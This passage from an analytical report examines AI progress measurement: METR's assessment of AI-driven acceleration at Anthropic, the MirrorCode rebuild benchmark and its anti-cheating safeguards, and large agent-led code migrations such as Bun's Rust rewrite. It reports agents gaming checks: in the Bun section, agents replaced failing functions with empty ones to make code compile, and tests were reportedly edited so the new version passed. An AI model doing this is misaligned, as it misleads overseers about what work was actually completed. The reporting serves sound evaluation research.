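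The three measures that had sped up were the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Two straight lines predicted them best overall, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for those that don't. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted the measures well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

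WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, since a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on writing code with so few attempts and no tools. The other three measures consist mostly of the easily checked work that such training targets. If Epoch AI's explanation is right, progress on work that is hard to check may not have sped up either. But one benchmark can't establish the explanation, and Epoch AI's test could easily have missed a change because it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

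### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A further speed-up may have begun in late 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited them while it was preparing to list on the stock market. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

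METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 onward as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Different choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

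The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would fit a different account, in which Claude Mythos was a single large jump and the rate of progress was the same before and after it. Suppose scores normally rise 10 points a year. A one-off jump of 9 extra points would bring that year's gain to 19, the same as a lasting 1.9-fold speed-up. The next year's gain would be 10 after a one-off jump but 19 with a lasting speed-up, so only later models can show which occurred. Adding the latest internal models favoured the lasting speed-up and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, but outsiders can't run those models to check.

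Much of the remaining evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. It also states that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

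The redactions matter even more for the cause of the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed that AI's own help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors playing a larger part in late 2025. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much help that would take. Models improve through more compute and better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour must rise ninefold, the square of the threefold improvement.

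Cotra's range was four to nine times at the start and perhaps ten by late 2026, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement is suggestive, but the calculation uses a very simple model. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, calls the figure very uncertain.

A doubling of the pace would have practical consequences for Anthropic, whose safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic would reach this threshold if AI plausibly made capabilities advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious about a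 separate early warning threshold. It considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed that threshold, but agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

The time-horizon results that Kinniment and colleagues published two weeks later can't confirm the speed-up, because they cover only public models and show little sign of a further speed-up. The evidence for faster progress at Anthropic is therefore reasonably strong if one trusts METR's reading of the private data, but much weaker if one relies on public models alone.

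### How long could a slowdown stay hidden?

Exponential growth can also be the start of an S-curve like those researchers have fitted to training runs. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four reasonable curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

A simple S-curve shows why. Let *E* be the horizon that exponential growth would produce by some date and *K* the level at which horizons finally stop rising. The actual horizon is then

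*h* = *E* / (1 + *E*/*K*)

An S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours is at 26.3 hours when exponential growth would have reached 27, the level of the best public models in November. METR's margin of error has usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so this difference would be undetectable. When exponential growth would have reached 250 hours, the S-curve is at 200, still well within the margin. It falls behind by a factor of two only when exponential growth would have reached 1,000 hours, which at 3.6 months per doubling is 19 months after the 27-hour result.

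A sudden slowdown would be easier to find, but it would still take several models. Suppose a new model sets a record every two months and the doubling time changes abruptly from four months to eight. If each horizon has an independent error with standard deviation *σ*, measured in doublings, the standard error of the slope through *n* new models is

*σ* / (2 × √((*n*³ − *n*)/12))

in doublings per month. An error of a factor of two in each direction at 95% confidence makes *σ* about 0.51. The new slope would be 0.125 doublings a month, compared with 0.25 before. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the gap between the slopes must be 2.8 standard errors, which takes eight models.

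| New doubling time (was 4 months) | Error in each horizon | New models needed | Months from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Factor of 2 | 8 | 14 |
| 8 months | Factor of 3.5 | 11 | 20 |
| 5 months | Factor of 2 | 14 | 26 |

The factor of 3.5 is roughly the size of the error in Opus 4.6's horizon, so a nearly saturated suite would delay discovery of the slowdown by six months. A milder slowdown, in which the doubling time rises from four months to five, would take more than two years to establish even with the better measurements.

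These figures are based only on comparing slopes. If we knew exactly where the old trend line lay and in which month the slowdown began, we could also use how far each new model fell below that line. Five models over ten months would then be enough to detect the slowdown. But that comparison requires the same tasks before and after the slowdown, and METR changed its tasks twice in 2026.

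## MirrorCode: rebuilding whole programs against hidden tests

The longest tasks METR had in early 2026 took people about 30 hours. Epoch AI and METR built the MirrorCode benchmark to find out whether models can complete projects that would take a person weeks or months. An agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and the copy has to behave exactly like the original. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the developers announced MirrorCode in April and later released a fuller version with more tests. In the results published in June, Claude Opus 4.7 came within one test of rebuilding a program that would take an engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks, but no model fully rebuilt any of the largest programs.

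### Working from the outside

All the original programs run from a command line, where a user types a command and the program prints text in reply. The agent can run the original with any input and see what it prints, but can't read its code. When rebuilding a calendar utility, for example, it could ask for February in a leap year or for a thirteenth month and note exactly what appears, including any error message. The agent also gets the program's documentation and some example tests. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the source code or download libraries.

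Willison's agent could translate from the Python version of the parser. A MirrorCode agent has a harder task because it must work out the structure of the whole program itself. The task is still easier than most software work in one respect, because the agent can use the original program to answer any question about what the new one should do. People who commission software rarely know what they want in that much detail. MirrorCode therefore measures how well an agent builds to an exact specification, but provides little evidence of whether the agent could have written that specification.

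Epoch AI uses a simple scaffold that gives the agent a command line, a text editor and a tool that can run the visible tests any number of times. When the record of the agent's work gets too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold condenses it and the agent continues. After several days, the agent has to rely on this condensed record, its own files and the test results to determine what it has already tried.

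Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* lists 25 programs, including Unix utilities, tools for storing and querying data, bioinformatics software, interpreters (which run code written in another language), and programs for analysing code, encrypting data and compressing files. Ten are classed as small and the other 15 as medium or large. An agent may have to write its version in any of six languages, and each combination of program and language counts as a separate task. Epoch AI has published 22 of the programs (132 tasks) and kept the other three private.

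### What the hidden tests catch

Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. Some come from the original program's test suite, some from real-world data, and some from inputs that a language model helped write. The agent passes the task only if its program prints exactly the same text as the original on every test.

This avoids a fault in much of SWE-bench Verified, where tests required function names or wording that the agent had no way of knowing. In MirrorCode, the agent can usually find such details by running the original program. But the tests are stricter than a user would need. A program fails if it gives a clearer error message or corrects a bug in the original. The tests also don't measure code quality, though poor quality was a common reason for METR's maintainers to reject patches that worked.

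On average, 34% of a program's tests are held out. An agent that stored the right answer to every visible test instead of rebuilding the program would pass about 66% of the tests and fail the task.

Held-out tests also catch honest mistakes, but not all of them. If the agent's program goes wrong on a share *q* of inputs, and the *n* hidden tests are a random sample of those inputs, the chance that every hidden test misses the fault is

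(1 − *q*)^*n*

The bioinformatics toolkit gotree has 2,001 tests, so about 680 would be hidden if its share matches the average. If those were a random sample of the inputs users might type, a fault that affects 1% of inputs would escape them about once in a thousand times, and one that affects 0.1% would escape about half the time. With only 100 hidden tests, even the 1% fault would escape 37% of the time. But the hidden tests are not a random sample, since they come from the same sources as the visible ones. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence that the agent rebuilt the program, but weaker evidence that the copy is safe to use in place of the original.

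Hidden tests would not stop an agent from submitting a thin wrapper that passes every command to the original program. Epoch AI prevents this by copying the agent's code to a separate scoring environment that doesn't contain the original. The scoring program also runs outside the environment where the agent works, so the agent can't tamper with it. Epoch AI then told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded. This is better evidence that the safeguards work than an absence of cheating in ordinary runs, although a later model might find a trick that these agents missed.

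### The gotree run

Biologists use gotree to edit and compare evolutionary trees. It has about 16,000 lines of Go code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best AI-written versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI considers this near-perfect, and most users would probably agree. Although this is the benchmark's best-known success, the benchmark's own rule counts the task as unsolved.

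Epoch AI and METR believe an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree. The top of that range is 8.5 times the bottom, or 3.1 doublings. At METR's recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, that is 11 months of progress, so the gotree result alone can't show how capable models were in any given month.

Even this range may be too narrow. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about six weeks, and applying the factor-of-four margin of METR's expert guesses would give a range from a week and a half to 23 weeks. METR's experts were judging much shorter tasks, and there is no particular reason to think people estimate long tasks more accurately.

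The run looks cheap under any of these estimates. Two weeks of work at the $50 an hour METR paid its less expensive testers would cost about $3,900, and 17 weeks at $100 an hour would cost about $65,000, which is 15 to 260 times the cost of the run. The comparison leaves out failed attempts and the cost of reviewing 16,000 lines of unfamiliar code before relying on it.

The result may also be consistent with METR's 27-hour horizon for the best public models in November, even though an older model nearly finished a job estimated to take between two and 17 working weeks. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 29% of two-week tasks and 6% of 17-week ones, so one near-success is unremarkable if the job takes two weeks but surprising if it takes 17.

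MirrorCode tasks are probably also easier for models than other work of the same length, because an agent can compare its program with the original thousands of times without getting bored. A person would spend much of those weeks making such comparisons. As with the parser port, several engineers could probably have shared some of the work by taking different commands once somebody had written the code for reading and storing trees.

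### Why the budget matters

Many software benchmarks allow $1 to $10 for an attempt. If Opus 4.7 spent its $251 evenly over the 14 hours, a $10 limit would have stopped it after 34 minutes. The unfinished program would have failed, giving the same result as a model that couldn't do the task at all.

Epoch AI allowed far more money and time. A single run on one of the largest programs cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model solved any of the large tasks, so this run also fell short of a complete solution.

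A bigger budget helps most while visible tests are failing, because the agent can spend the extra tokens finding the cause. Once they all pass, it has to invent its own inputs to find any remaining differences between the original program and its rebuild. An agent that stops when the visible tests pass may fail a hidden test with most of its budget unspent. Two models with the same budget can therefore get different results because one keeps checking for longer, so the benchmark partly measures persistence.

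It also matters whether the limit is in money, tokens or hours. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1. A fixed dollar limit would therefore have restricted GPT-5.5 more than GPT-5, and Opus 4.7 less than Opus 4.1. Higher spending doesn't seem to explain all of the recent progress, since Opus 4.7 led the benchmark and cost less than Opus 4.1. Opus 4.7 may not have worked more efficiently, though, because a cut in the price per token would also lower the cost.

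Epoch AI later changed the limits for its public leaderboard, along with the choice of tasks:

| Setting | June paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | 15 medium and large |
| Languages | All six for small and medium programs | Two for each program, usually Go and Ada |
| Tokens per attempt | 1 billion, except for large programs | 10 billion |
| Time per attempt | No limit | 7 days |

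The leaderboard's rules would have ended the 19-day run just over a third of the way through. A limit in days also favours models that run on faster hardware, which can do more work in the same time. But on medium programs, an agent gets ten times as many tokens as before. The new rules could therefore raise or lower a model's score on the same program, depending on which limit it reaches first.

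Large budgets make the benchmark expensive to run. The leaderboard has 30 tasks (15 programs, each in two languages), and Epoch AI runs each task three times, so testing one model takes 90 attempts. If every attempt cost as much as the gotree run, the total would be about $22,600. At $2,600 an attempt, it would be $234,000.

### Did the models remember the programs?

The programs are open source, so models have probably seen the original code in training, which could help even though the agent can't look at the code during the task. The documentation describes what a program does but not how the code is organised. A model that remembered the organisation would have a head start on the part of the work that MirrorCode was meant to test.

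Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed to rebuild programs that showed evidence of memorisation. Epoch AI therefore concluded that memorisation did not dominate the results but might still have contributed to them.

That caution is justified. The failures show that remembering some of a program's code isn't enough to rebuild it, which is unsurprising if the program is large. The successes on programs that passed the screen would be more convincing if the screen could detect every useful kind of memory. That is hard with code, because two programs can do the same thing in the same way with hardly a line in common, so a model could remember how a program works without reproducing its text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) calls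 this functional memorisation, and studies it by comparing a version of the model Olmo-3-32B that had trained on certain code with one that had not. Nobody outside the laboratories can make that comparison for Opus 4.7, because it requires a second copy of the model that has never seen gotree.

The choice of language offers some protection against memorization. A model that has to write in Ada can't simply reproduce Go code from memory, and it has seen much less Ada than Go in training. But it could still reuse the original program's overall design, the order in which that program processes data, or how it handles edge cases.

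The tests may also have leaked into models' training data. Some derive from the original programs' own test suites, which are usually published with the code, so a test hidden from the agent during the task can still resemble something the model was trained on. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes adding copies of a mathematics test to the training data of small models. A single copy was enough to push a model's prediction error below the lowest level expected from training without the test, though training on more fresh data weakened the effect. This shows that rare exposure isn't automatically harmless. But the largest of these models had 344 million parameters, and mathematics answers are much shorter than programs, so we can't infer from this experiment how much leaked tests would help a frontier model on MirrorCode.

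Publishing 22 of the programs creates a further risk because developers can now train later models directly on the tasks. The private programs guard against this, but only two of them are on the leaderboard, where they supply 4 of the 30 tasks and 12 of the 90 attempts. With so few private attempts, a model would need a very large advantage on the public tasks to show clearly that it had benefited from training on them. Models may also have seen the private programs' code if those programs are open source. Epoch AI expects the abilities it measured to carry over to unfamiliar software. The most direct way to test this would be to use programs newer than the models' training data.

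### How much room is left

In June, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. Epoch AI says that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and solved only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. By that estimate, the best score nearly doubled in a year, and the gain came from more complex programs.

Small programs make up a large part of these scores. If each program counts equally and Opus 4.7 solved all ten small ones, they would contribute 40 of its 56 points. The other 16 points would come from about four of the 15 medium and large programs. Opus 4.7 would then score only about 27% on those 15, which are the ones the leaderboard uses, with no change in ability. If it missed some of the small programs, its score on the others would be higher. Comparing a June score with a later leaderboard score could therefore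 easily suggest a decline that never happened or hide a real improvement.

The all-or-nothing rule makes it harder to judge how much room models have left to improve. According to The Decoder, models usually passed at least 90% of the tests even when they failed a task. If a program had 40 equally tested commands, a model could pass 90% of the tests with four commands missing entirely, or with small errors scattered across all 40. Those errors might take an hour to fix, or they might come from a basic design mistake. As models improve, they could go from 90% to 99% of the tests on every large program without raising their score, then gain many points at once. A flat stretch in MirrorCode scores is therefore weak evidence of a plateau unless the share of tests passed is also flat.

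The small number of programs adds to the uncertainty. For a model that scores 50% on the leaderboard, the standard error from the choice of 15 programs could be as large as 13 points. Running each task three times reduces the effect of lucky attempts but doesn't add any programs. Comparing models on the same 15 programs is more precise, but a difference of a few points is still weak evidence that one model is better.

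Models have also improved since June. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous high. Index scores can't be converted into MirrorCode scores, but the record makes the June results a poor guide to what the best models can now rebuild. Epoch AI still describes MirrorCode as not fully solved. As of June, no model had solved any of its largest programs, which Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer months. That left far more room for improvement than the last few points of SWE-bench Verified.

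## Software migrations and large builds checked by test suites

In MirrorCode, a single agent works without help. A company that uses agents on its own software can give them the source code, run dozens at once and have an engineer step in when something goes wrong. In 2026 several companies did this with programs far larger than gotree. Their accounts are good evidence of what such projects cost and how they go wrong, but poor evidence of how often they succeed.

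### Bun in eleven days

Sumner began writing Bun in 2021 in Zig, a language in which the programmer has to release memory when it is no longer needed. Forgetting to release it wastes memory, and releasing it twice can crash the program. Bun had many bugs of both kinds. Rust's compiler rejects much of the code that causes them. Sumner estimated that rewriting Bun's 535,496 lines in Rust by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. In May 2026 he completed the rewrite in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, so Sumner was reporting on his employer's product.

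He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude wrote up the results as a guide for the other agents. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 files. One agent wrote each piece of code, and two others looked for bugs in it. These reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Another agent then made the corrections.

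None of the translated code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents used them as a list of things to fix. Once Bun could start, the agents worked from the failing tests in its test suite instead. As with the parser port, the same suite could check both the original and the translated code. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On May 14 every test passed on all six supported platforms, and Sumner merged the new code. On Linux alone, the suite had 60,624 tests that made almost 1.4 million checks.

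Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when they went wrong. Two minutes into the main translation, they were undoing each other's work with version-control commands, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. The code would then have compiled without those functions being translated. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

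The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Three engineers work about 6,000 hours in a year, so if Sumner's estimate is right, that is roughly $27 for each hour of human work replaced. This figure leaves out Sumner's own time.

### What Bun's tests missed

By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In Zig, the code inside an assertion (a check that some condition holds) always runs. The Rust version used assertions that the compiler removes from release builds, along with the code inside them. One of these contained a call that registered a file for live reloading, so live reloading worked in the developers' debug builds but broke in some cases for users.

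Another regression came from a placeholder that an agent never replaced. It was 64 instead of the original 2,048, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed. A test would have caught this only if it had created several hundred thousand filenames.

The tests themselves are also disputed. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. heise online's *AI Porting* describes criticism on GitHub that some old tests had been changed so the Rust version would pass. Both accounts can be true, because an edited test is neither skipped nor deleted. Some edits may have been justified, as with the test that failed because the new version could handle an input the old one refused. But a test is weaker evidence if it changed during the same project as the code it checks.

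Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside its Claude Code tool since June 17. The first stable Bun release to include it was announced on August 20 (Bun, 2026), 14 weeks after the merge. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists several missed release dates, starting with July 7. The release also added many features and fixed more than 2,900 issues, so the rewrite may not have caused the delay. Still, the 11 days cover only the work of passing the tests, and users waited much longer for a stable version.

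### A compiler from sixteen agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes a February 2026 project with much less supervision. A C compiler translates C programs into processor instructions. Carlini asked 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write one in Rust that could compile Linux. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. They had no internet access, though the model had almost certainly seen the source code of other compilers in training.

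With no agent in charge, each one picked its own next task and claimed it by adding a file to a shared folder, so that no other agent would start on it. Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests. He kept their output short because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. He also added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests, since an agent left alone would spend hours running all of them.

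The compiler passed 99% of most standard test suites and could build a working Linux for three families of processors. It also built the database SQLite and the video game Doom. But it could not produce compact enough code for the first stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, so it used GCC, an established compiler, for that stage. Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of turning code into a working program, still had bugs. Even with all its optimisations switched off, GCC produced more efficient programs.

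Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults and mostly failed, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of what the model could do.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, examined the result in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). According to Willison (2026), Lattner was generally impressed and thinks AI is taking over rewriting and translation work, leaving design as the more important human job.

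### Why the test loop helps

In both projects, agents changed the code, ran the tests, repaired what failed and repeated. A simple model shows why this helps so much on long jobs. Suppose a project needs *n* steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*. Without any checking, the chance that every step is right is

*p*^*n*

With *p* = 99% and *n* = 500, that is only 0.7%. Now suppose that a test after each step always detects a mistake, and the agent may try each step up to *k* times. The chance becomes

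(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)^*n*

With three tries, a step fails only if the agent gets it wrong three times in a row, which happens once in a million steps. The chance that all 500 steps are right is then 99.95%, whereas the same model with the same error rate would almost certainly fail without retries. The retries add little work, since the agent needs about 505 tries on average instead of 500.

This calculation assumes that the check never misses a mistake and that each new try has the same chance of success as the first. Relaxing either assumption changes the result a great deal:

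| Conditions for 500 steps at 99% reliability | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|
| No check, one try | 0.7% |
| Perfect check, up to three independent tries | 99.95% |
| Same, but the check misses 10% of mistakes | 60% |
| Perfect check, but the agent can never do 0.5% of the steps | 8% |

The third row resembles the case of Bun, whose tests caught thousands of mistakes and missed at least 19. Better tests or a different kind of check would help in such a case, but more tries would not, because the agent has no reason to repeat a step that has passed. Since the merge, Bun's developers have fed its parsers 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which has led to about 15 fixes.

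The last row is closer to Carlini's compiler. Retrying fixes failures caused by bad luck, but not those caused by something the model doesn't know how to do. In the table, half of the agent's failures are of the second kind, which is enough to make the project fail 92% of the time. A person who notices the problem can often get the agents past it, as Sumner did by changing the instructions, so the success of a supervised project overstates how well the agents would do alone.

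The model also assumes that finished steps stay finished. If each repair breaks *r* other things on average, fixing *N* faults takes about

*N* / (1 − *r*)

repairs. At *r* = 0.1, the agents do 11% more work than they would otherwise. At *r* = 0.5 they do twice as much, and at *r* = 1 they never finish. As a program grows, more of its parts depend on each other and *r* tends to rise. This may be why progress on the compiler slowed near the end even though its tests still showed what was wrong. Carlini responded by adding automatic checks that stopped new changes from breaking existing code.

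### When no test suite is complete

Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes a later migration in which the check was harder to build than the program. Customers' software and Anthropic's own apps send requests to Claude through the Messages API. Traffic had grown about 1,800-fold since early 2024, and a Rust version would need much less processing power per request than the Python one. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week.

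A test suite was not enough to show that the new version was safe to use, because customers had come to rely on rare cases and quirks that no test covered. A customer's program might depend on the exact wording of an error message that Anthropic had never meant to guarantee. Anthropic therefore used the old API as the standard for the new one, and teams of agents found and fixed the differences.

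TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that this verification took months and that the finished version cut processor use by 70%. Smith (2026) concludes in *Anthropic's Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives* that writing code is becoming easier than proving it works.

Like MirrorCode's hidden tests, this comparison can miss rare differences. To have a 95% chance of seeing a difference that affects one request in a million, the developers must compare about three million requests. However long the comparison runs, it will miss a difference that appears only in requests nobody sends during that time. The method also treats the old version's bugs as correct, which is what customers who depend on those bugs want.

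Other companies have reported similar projects since the summer. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a port that came to 800,000 lines of Rust and would have been unaffordable before agents. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft moved a system from Python to Rust while people were using it. Anthropic also reports that individual developers at the company migrated ten code packages in a month. In one case, Mike Krieger turned a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend, using hundreds of agents, three rounds of review and a final comparison with the original.

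### Greenblatt's forecast

Projects like these led Ryan Greenblatt to raise his forecasts sharply. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in April 2026, he argues that METR's time horizons greatly understate what agents can do on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He estimates that the 50% horizon on these tasks is about 20 times METR's figure and thinks well over 100 times is plausible. He had previously expected about four times.

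His evidence included Carlini's compiler, some results in cybersecurity, and unpublished work by METR and Epoch AI on rebuilding programs. He had also used AI agents on two large software projects of his own, which he did not identify. He thought each would take people 3 to 30 years of work. With an hour or two of written guidance and some later reminders to continue, the agents did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects but had bugs and missing features. The code quality was low in both projects.

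These two projects are weaker evidence than they first appear, because a time horizon counts only finished tasks. An agent that has done 12 months' worth of a three-year project has not completed a 12-month task, since it could choose the easier parts and leave the rest.

Greenblatt's explanation is that easy checks help both in training and while the agent works, and he thinks the second effect is much larger. An agent with poor judgement can still finish a project if a test keeps exposing its bad decisions. SWE-bench separates the two effects because developers can train on similar tasks, but the agent can't see the tests that will grade its patch. Greenblatt thinks the gap between such tasks and those the agent can check itself is much wider than the gap between such tasks and work that is hard to check at all.

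He also expects horizons on these tasks to grow faster than exponentially. An agent that could notice and repair every mistake would have no limit on the length of its work, so each doubling should become easier as agents approach that point.

In March he guessed that the 50% horizon on these tasks was between one month and several years, if the agents' budget was about what it would cost to hire a person. The low end fits METR's measurements at the time, since twenty times Opus 4.6's 12 hours is 240 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. He expected the horizon to reach "years to decades" by the end of 2026.

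He expected the 90% horizon to be far shorter, more like hours or days. On METR's curve, a model with a 50% horizon of one working year and a 90% horizon of 20 hours would have a slope of about 0.33, roughly half that of real models on METR's tasks. Its success would depend much less on a task's length and more on its type.

With a few weeks of the year left, nobody has measured a success rate on a broad set of such tasks, so the forecast can't be scored directly. METR's best public horizon in November was 27 hours. Twenty times that is about three months of full-time work, and reaching two years would take a factor of nearly 150. But the factor of 20 may not apply to METR's new tasks, because Greenblatt estimated it from the old ones.

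The direct evidence is mixed. Sumner estimated that Bun was about three years of human work, but an engineer closely supervised the work. In MirrorCode, no model had fully rebuilt any of the largest programs, which represent months of work, by June, though the scoring is strict and models have improved since. The forecast is probably too high for agents working alone, but it would not be surprising if agents with occasional human help could now finish half of the suitable projects that would take a person a year.

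### One long task or many short ones?

Another possible explanation for these successes, which would make them less impressive, is that a rewrite can be split into short tasks. Someone who joins for a day can pick a failing test, look up what the old program does, make the new one match, and run the other tests to check that nothing broke. A large team of such people could finish the job without anyone understanding all of it. On this view, a task's length should be measured by how long each person would have to stay on the project for a large, changing team to finish it. For many rewrites this might be a few days, even if the total work adds up to several years.

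Bun fits this description quite well. Its files averaged about 370 lines, so agents could translate most of them separately using the guide. Agents also tend to have roughly the same faults as a huge team of newcomers, who would make many mistakes in code the tests don't cover and leave code that is hard to maintain.

Greenblatt broadly agrees, and thinks it reasonably likely that the horizon would be only a few days on this measure. But he points out that a short horizon would then matter more, because agents that can each handle a week of work could do very large projects if somebody divided them up. He notes that the team can't be unlimited, since the agents cost no more than the people they replace, and suggests allowing the changing team at most 100 times the labour the task would normally need.

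In Carlini's project, 16 agents worked on a compiler in parallel. While many tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. When the agents moved on to compiling Linux, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with GCC and only a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the build failed, the new compiler had mishandled at least one of the selected files, so different agents could look for different bugs.

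The experiment supports two explanations. Agents may depend on being able to divide the work, or they may have benefited from a more informative check. The check had shown only that Linux didn't work, but mixing in GCC let it show roughly where the fault was, which might have helped a single agent just as much.

Tasks that are either easy to check or easy to divide, but not both, would help show which property matters more to agents' success. A program whose parts all depend on each other, such as a database that keeps copies of its data consistent in several places, can have a thorough test suite and still be hard to divide. Writing reference pages for 500 unrelated functions is easy to divide, but no test can check whether a page is clear. If agents did as well on the database as on a rewrite that takes people equally long, the checks would be the main cause of their success. If they did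 well on the reference pages and badly on the database, the main cause would be that the work is easy to divide. Greenblatt expects agents to have more trouble with software like the database, because it is harder to build through small repairs.

Researchers could also test the explanation on people. They could give a rewrite to a team whose members each leave after a day and pass on only the code, the test results and their notes. They could then compare the team's total hours with those of a stable team. If the changing team needed twice as many hours, the rewrite would effectively be a collection of short tasks. If it needed 50 times as many, or never finished, the rewrite would require sustained understanding, and an agent team that completed it would be doing work of that kind.

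If checks are the main cause, more training should soon let agents complete month-long tasks that can't be split, as long as those tasks have tests. If the main cause is being able to divide the work, progress on such tasks will probably follow METR's slower trend, while rewrites keep getting larger and cheaper.

### Projects that nobody selected

Published migrations are a biased sample, because a company is much more likely to write about a rewrite that worked than about one it abandoned. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists five recent rewrites by well-known companies. Three were complete, two were still under way and none had failed. We can't reliably estimate the success rate of rewrites from a list like this.

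Repeating one project with several models avoids part of the problem. Carlini gave the compiler task to every model in the Claude 4 series. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce one that passed large test suites, but it couldn't compile any large real project. The compiler Opus 4.6 produced could compile Linux. This is progress on a fixed task, but it is only one task, and Carlini's test setup may have improved along with the models.

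In 2025, researchers at Amazon released MigrationBench, which tests whether a model can update open-source projects from Java 8 to newer versions. An updated project has to build and pass its existing tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working in a loop that fed build errors back to it, succeeded on about 62% of a set of 300 projects chosen for their difficulty. When it also had to move each project to the latest major versions of its libraries, the rate fell to about 27%.

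Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models would almost certainly do better. The drop from 62% to 27% is more useful than either figure because the projects and model were the same in both cases, so a success rate for "migration" means little without knowing how much had to change. Updating a project within one language is also a much smaller job than moving it to another, as Bun's developers did, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often that larger job fails.

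## Optimisation tasks with no top score

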